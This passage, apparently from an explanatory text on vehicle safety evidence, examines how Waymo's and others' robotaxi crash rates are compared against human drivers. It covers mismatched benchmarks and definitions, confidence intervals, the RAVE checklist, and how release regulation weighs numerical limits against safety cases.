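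| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row unfairly compares scratches that a human driver would ignore with crashes that people reported to the police. The second row is conservative because it counts every doubtful case against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues knew which cases were Waymo's, so readers have to trust their judgement. Their reasoning did pass one check, since the records showed police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases and only 16% of the "no" cases.

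The results behind the average also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes, and the interval for Waymo's rate there is about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The study had too few crashes with cyclists (three) and pedestrians (one) to support firm conclusions about either.

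The comparison with human drivers has several limitations. The study left motorways out of the human figures because Waymo's cars didn't use them, but it couldn't match speed limits or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and makes the 81% reduction in injury crashes look larger. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a deployment "safe".

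### Which human drivers?

Waymo's own comparison uses more recent data and finds larger reductions. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes, when human drivers would have had 58. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, so far below the human benchmark of 0.21 that chance can't explain the gap.

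The choice of benchmark can change the size of the reduction. For injury crashes in San Francisco, IIHS used a human rate of 1.27 per million miles and Waymo used 6.71. IIHS counted only police-recorded crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous, and added an estimate for unreported injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, and the reduction there is large in both studies (76% and 90%). But the estimate for unreported crashes comes from national data, and without it Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

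Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new cars with expensive sensors to an average fleet that includes old cars mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair point about what causes the reduction, but it matters less to a city that wants to know whether replacing average traffic with these cars would reduce injuries. A city whose robotaxis would replace professional drivers needs a different benchmark, and New York is a cautionary example.

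### Three crashes against sixteen

In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire fleet.

City Journal reports 3 crashes in 220 million miles for Waymo and 16 in 1.75 billion miles for the for-hire fleet.

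| | Crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 3 | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.040 |
| New York for-hire fleet | 16 | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.2, so the data are compatible with Waymo being three times safer or five times more dangerous. The calculation treats each of the 19 crashes as a random draw between the two fleets. Waymo drove 11% of the combined miles, so if the fleets were equally safe, each crash would have an 11% chance of being Waymo's, and there would be a 36% chance that three or more of the 19 were Waymo's. The report acknowledged that the rates might be comparable.

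An interval accounts only for chance. The worse problem with this comparison is that it used two definitions of serious injury. For all New York traffic, the report counted about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. For the for-hire fleet, it counted 16 such crashes and 15 fatal ones, which would mean that taxis almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone. City Journal explains that the taxi regulator's category covers only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability, while the citywide figure includes fractures and concussions. The same mismatch probably produced the report's claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than average drivers.

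The researchers later retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). On the page for its full report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans now calls Waymo's early record encouraging but says that firm conclusions require more miles in more conditions.

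City Journal's correction is also uncertain because it relies on an untested assumption that the ratio of serious to fatal crashes is the same for the for-hire fleet as for the whole city. That assumption raises the 16 to about 190 and would make Waymo eight times safer. Comparing only fatal crashes avoids the problem of definitions, and the rates are almost identical (2 in 220 million miles for Waymo and 15 in 1.75 billion for the for-hire fleet), but two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. The most reliable result is for crashes with any injury, where Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million miles and the for-hire fleet's was 2.15.

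Even that comparison is between different places. Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that a record from Atlanta and Phoenix reveals very little about New York's streets, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Nessen cautioned against extrapolating from one place to another. Waymo's eight-car pilot in New York had no reported crashes, but each car had a person behind the wheel.

### A monitor in the car

A crash rate is hard to interpret when a human monitor is on board, because it reflects the performance of the car and the person together. For example, Electrek, a news site, reported in January 2026 that Tesla's early robotaxis crashed at three times the rate of human drivers, even with a monitor in the car.

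The meaning of "three times" the human crash rate depends on which crashes were counted. The figure may compare every contact Tesla had to report with only those human crashes that reached the police. Compared that way, Waymo's rate was 1.8 times the human rate, but in the same data it was 68% lower than the human rate once the definitions matched. If about a fifth of Tesla's reports were serious enough for a person to call the police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's comparable rate would also be below the human rate. If the definitions already matched, three times the human rate would be alarming.

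The monitor, by contrast, lowers the figure, because the crashes it prevents aren't counted. IIHS handled this by calculating Waymo's rate only from driverless miles. It couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because the federal order requires crash reports but not mileage.

### A checklist for crash comparisons

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS, universities and other companies had foreseen most of these problems. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, give fifteen recommendations for comparing the record of automated vehicles with a benchmark. These are the ones that matter most to someone reading a crash rate:

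| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Match the definitions of crashes and of exposure | The New York comparison used two definitions of a serious injury |
| Where a bias remains, err against the automated vehicle | IIHS counted the 39 "maybe" crashes of driverless Waymo cars |
| Quantify the uncertainty | A ratio of 1.5 had an interval from 0.3 to 5.2 |
| Describe the deployment | Waymo's cars in the IIHS study had no driver and used no motorways |
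| Be careful about inferring severe crashes from minor ones | Fewer scrapes need not mean fewer deaths |
| Give incidents per mile, not miles per incident | Going from 4 crashes per million miles to 2 is plainly a halving |

Matching exposure also requires counting the same thing in both crash rates, as Waymo illustrates with national figures. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second rate is the right benchmark. Against the first, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous.

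The checklist applies to fleets already on the road and doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate. A study could follow all fifteen of its recommendations and still show that a fleet should stop driving.

### What the rules require before release

Regulators mostly haven't made such rates a condition for release. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal government has no general approval process for automated drivers before they go on sale or into service. The federal reporting order applies only after a crash. Some states also require permits, and New York requires a person behind the wheel. By July 2026, Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) had pointed readers to a push for new federal safety rules on autonomous cars.

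The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the qualitative standard that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, and harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive.

In its 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems, the European Union suggested an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but let manufacturers justify others. By the rule of three, showing that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. The regulation didn't require such a test and left manufacturers to support their target with a mixture of simulation, track tests, road tests and analysis.

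That mixture usually takes the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including hazards, maintenance and how the developer will notice that an assumption was wrong, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. The United Nations' approach to automated driving combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, physical tests and monitoring in service. Neither approach requires a fixed confidence bound on the crash rate as a general condition of release.

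Waymo follows the same division. It says that it decides whether a release is "safe enough" through its safety case, and that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The statistics then serve as a check on the release decision.

### A number or an argument?

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that a developer can fail to meet it. If a regulator fixes the event, the limit, the confidence level and the number of trials, the developer can't reinterpret a bad result afterwards, and an outsider can repeat the calculation. A safety case is easier to adjust in the developer's favor, since the developer writes it, chooses the evidence and, at Waymo, sets the approval guidelines. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only with mileage figures that a company provided voluntarily, which suggests that outsiders could check little if developers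 published only arguments.

Statistical evidence is weakest for the most serious harms. Before release, no developer can drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to bound a death rate. City Journal criticizes New York's legislators for demanding statistical certainty while banning the driving that could produce it. A single rate also omits dangers that nobody defined as events to count. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A crash rate counts this as one collision, but much of the danger lay in what the car did after the impact. A hazard analysis that covers the case of a person under the car could reveal this danger before any crash. The incident helped end Cruise's driverless service, regardless of the service's average crash rate.

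Software updates also make mileage records harder to use as evidence. Waymo accumulated its miles over several years and many software versions, so the total doesn't measure the safety of the current one. A developer can argue in a safety case that a change is harmless, but the argument may be wrong. For serious injuries, Waymo can check that argument against its driving record fairly quickly, but only after the new version is on the road. To show a rate below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a new version needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo added 51 million miles between April and June 2026, so its fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks.

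The two approaches work best on different harms. When violations are common enough to count, as with the delivery robot's collisions, deployment should almost always require an upper bound on the violation rate that is below a set limit. An elaborate argument shouldn't justify deploying a policy that fails this test. For rarer and more serious harms, the decision has to rest on an argument about design, such as the robot's low weight and speed, with measurements supporting each step.

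Limiting exposure allows time to gather evidence for that argument. The second university could begin with two robots and an attendant, and decide in advance what bound would allow ten robots and what events would stop the programme. One serious injury might be enough to stop it, even if the collision rate were still under its limit.
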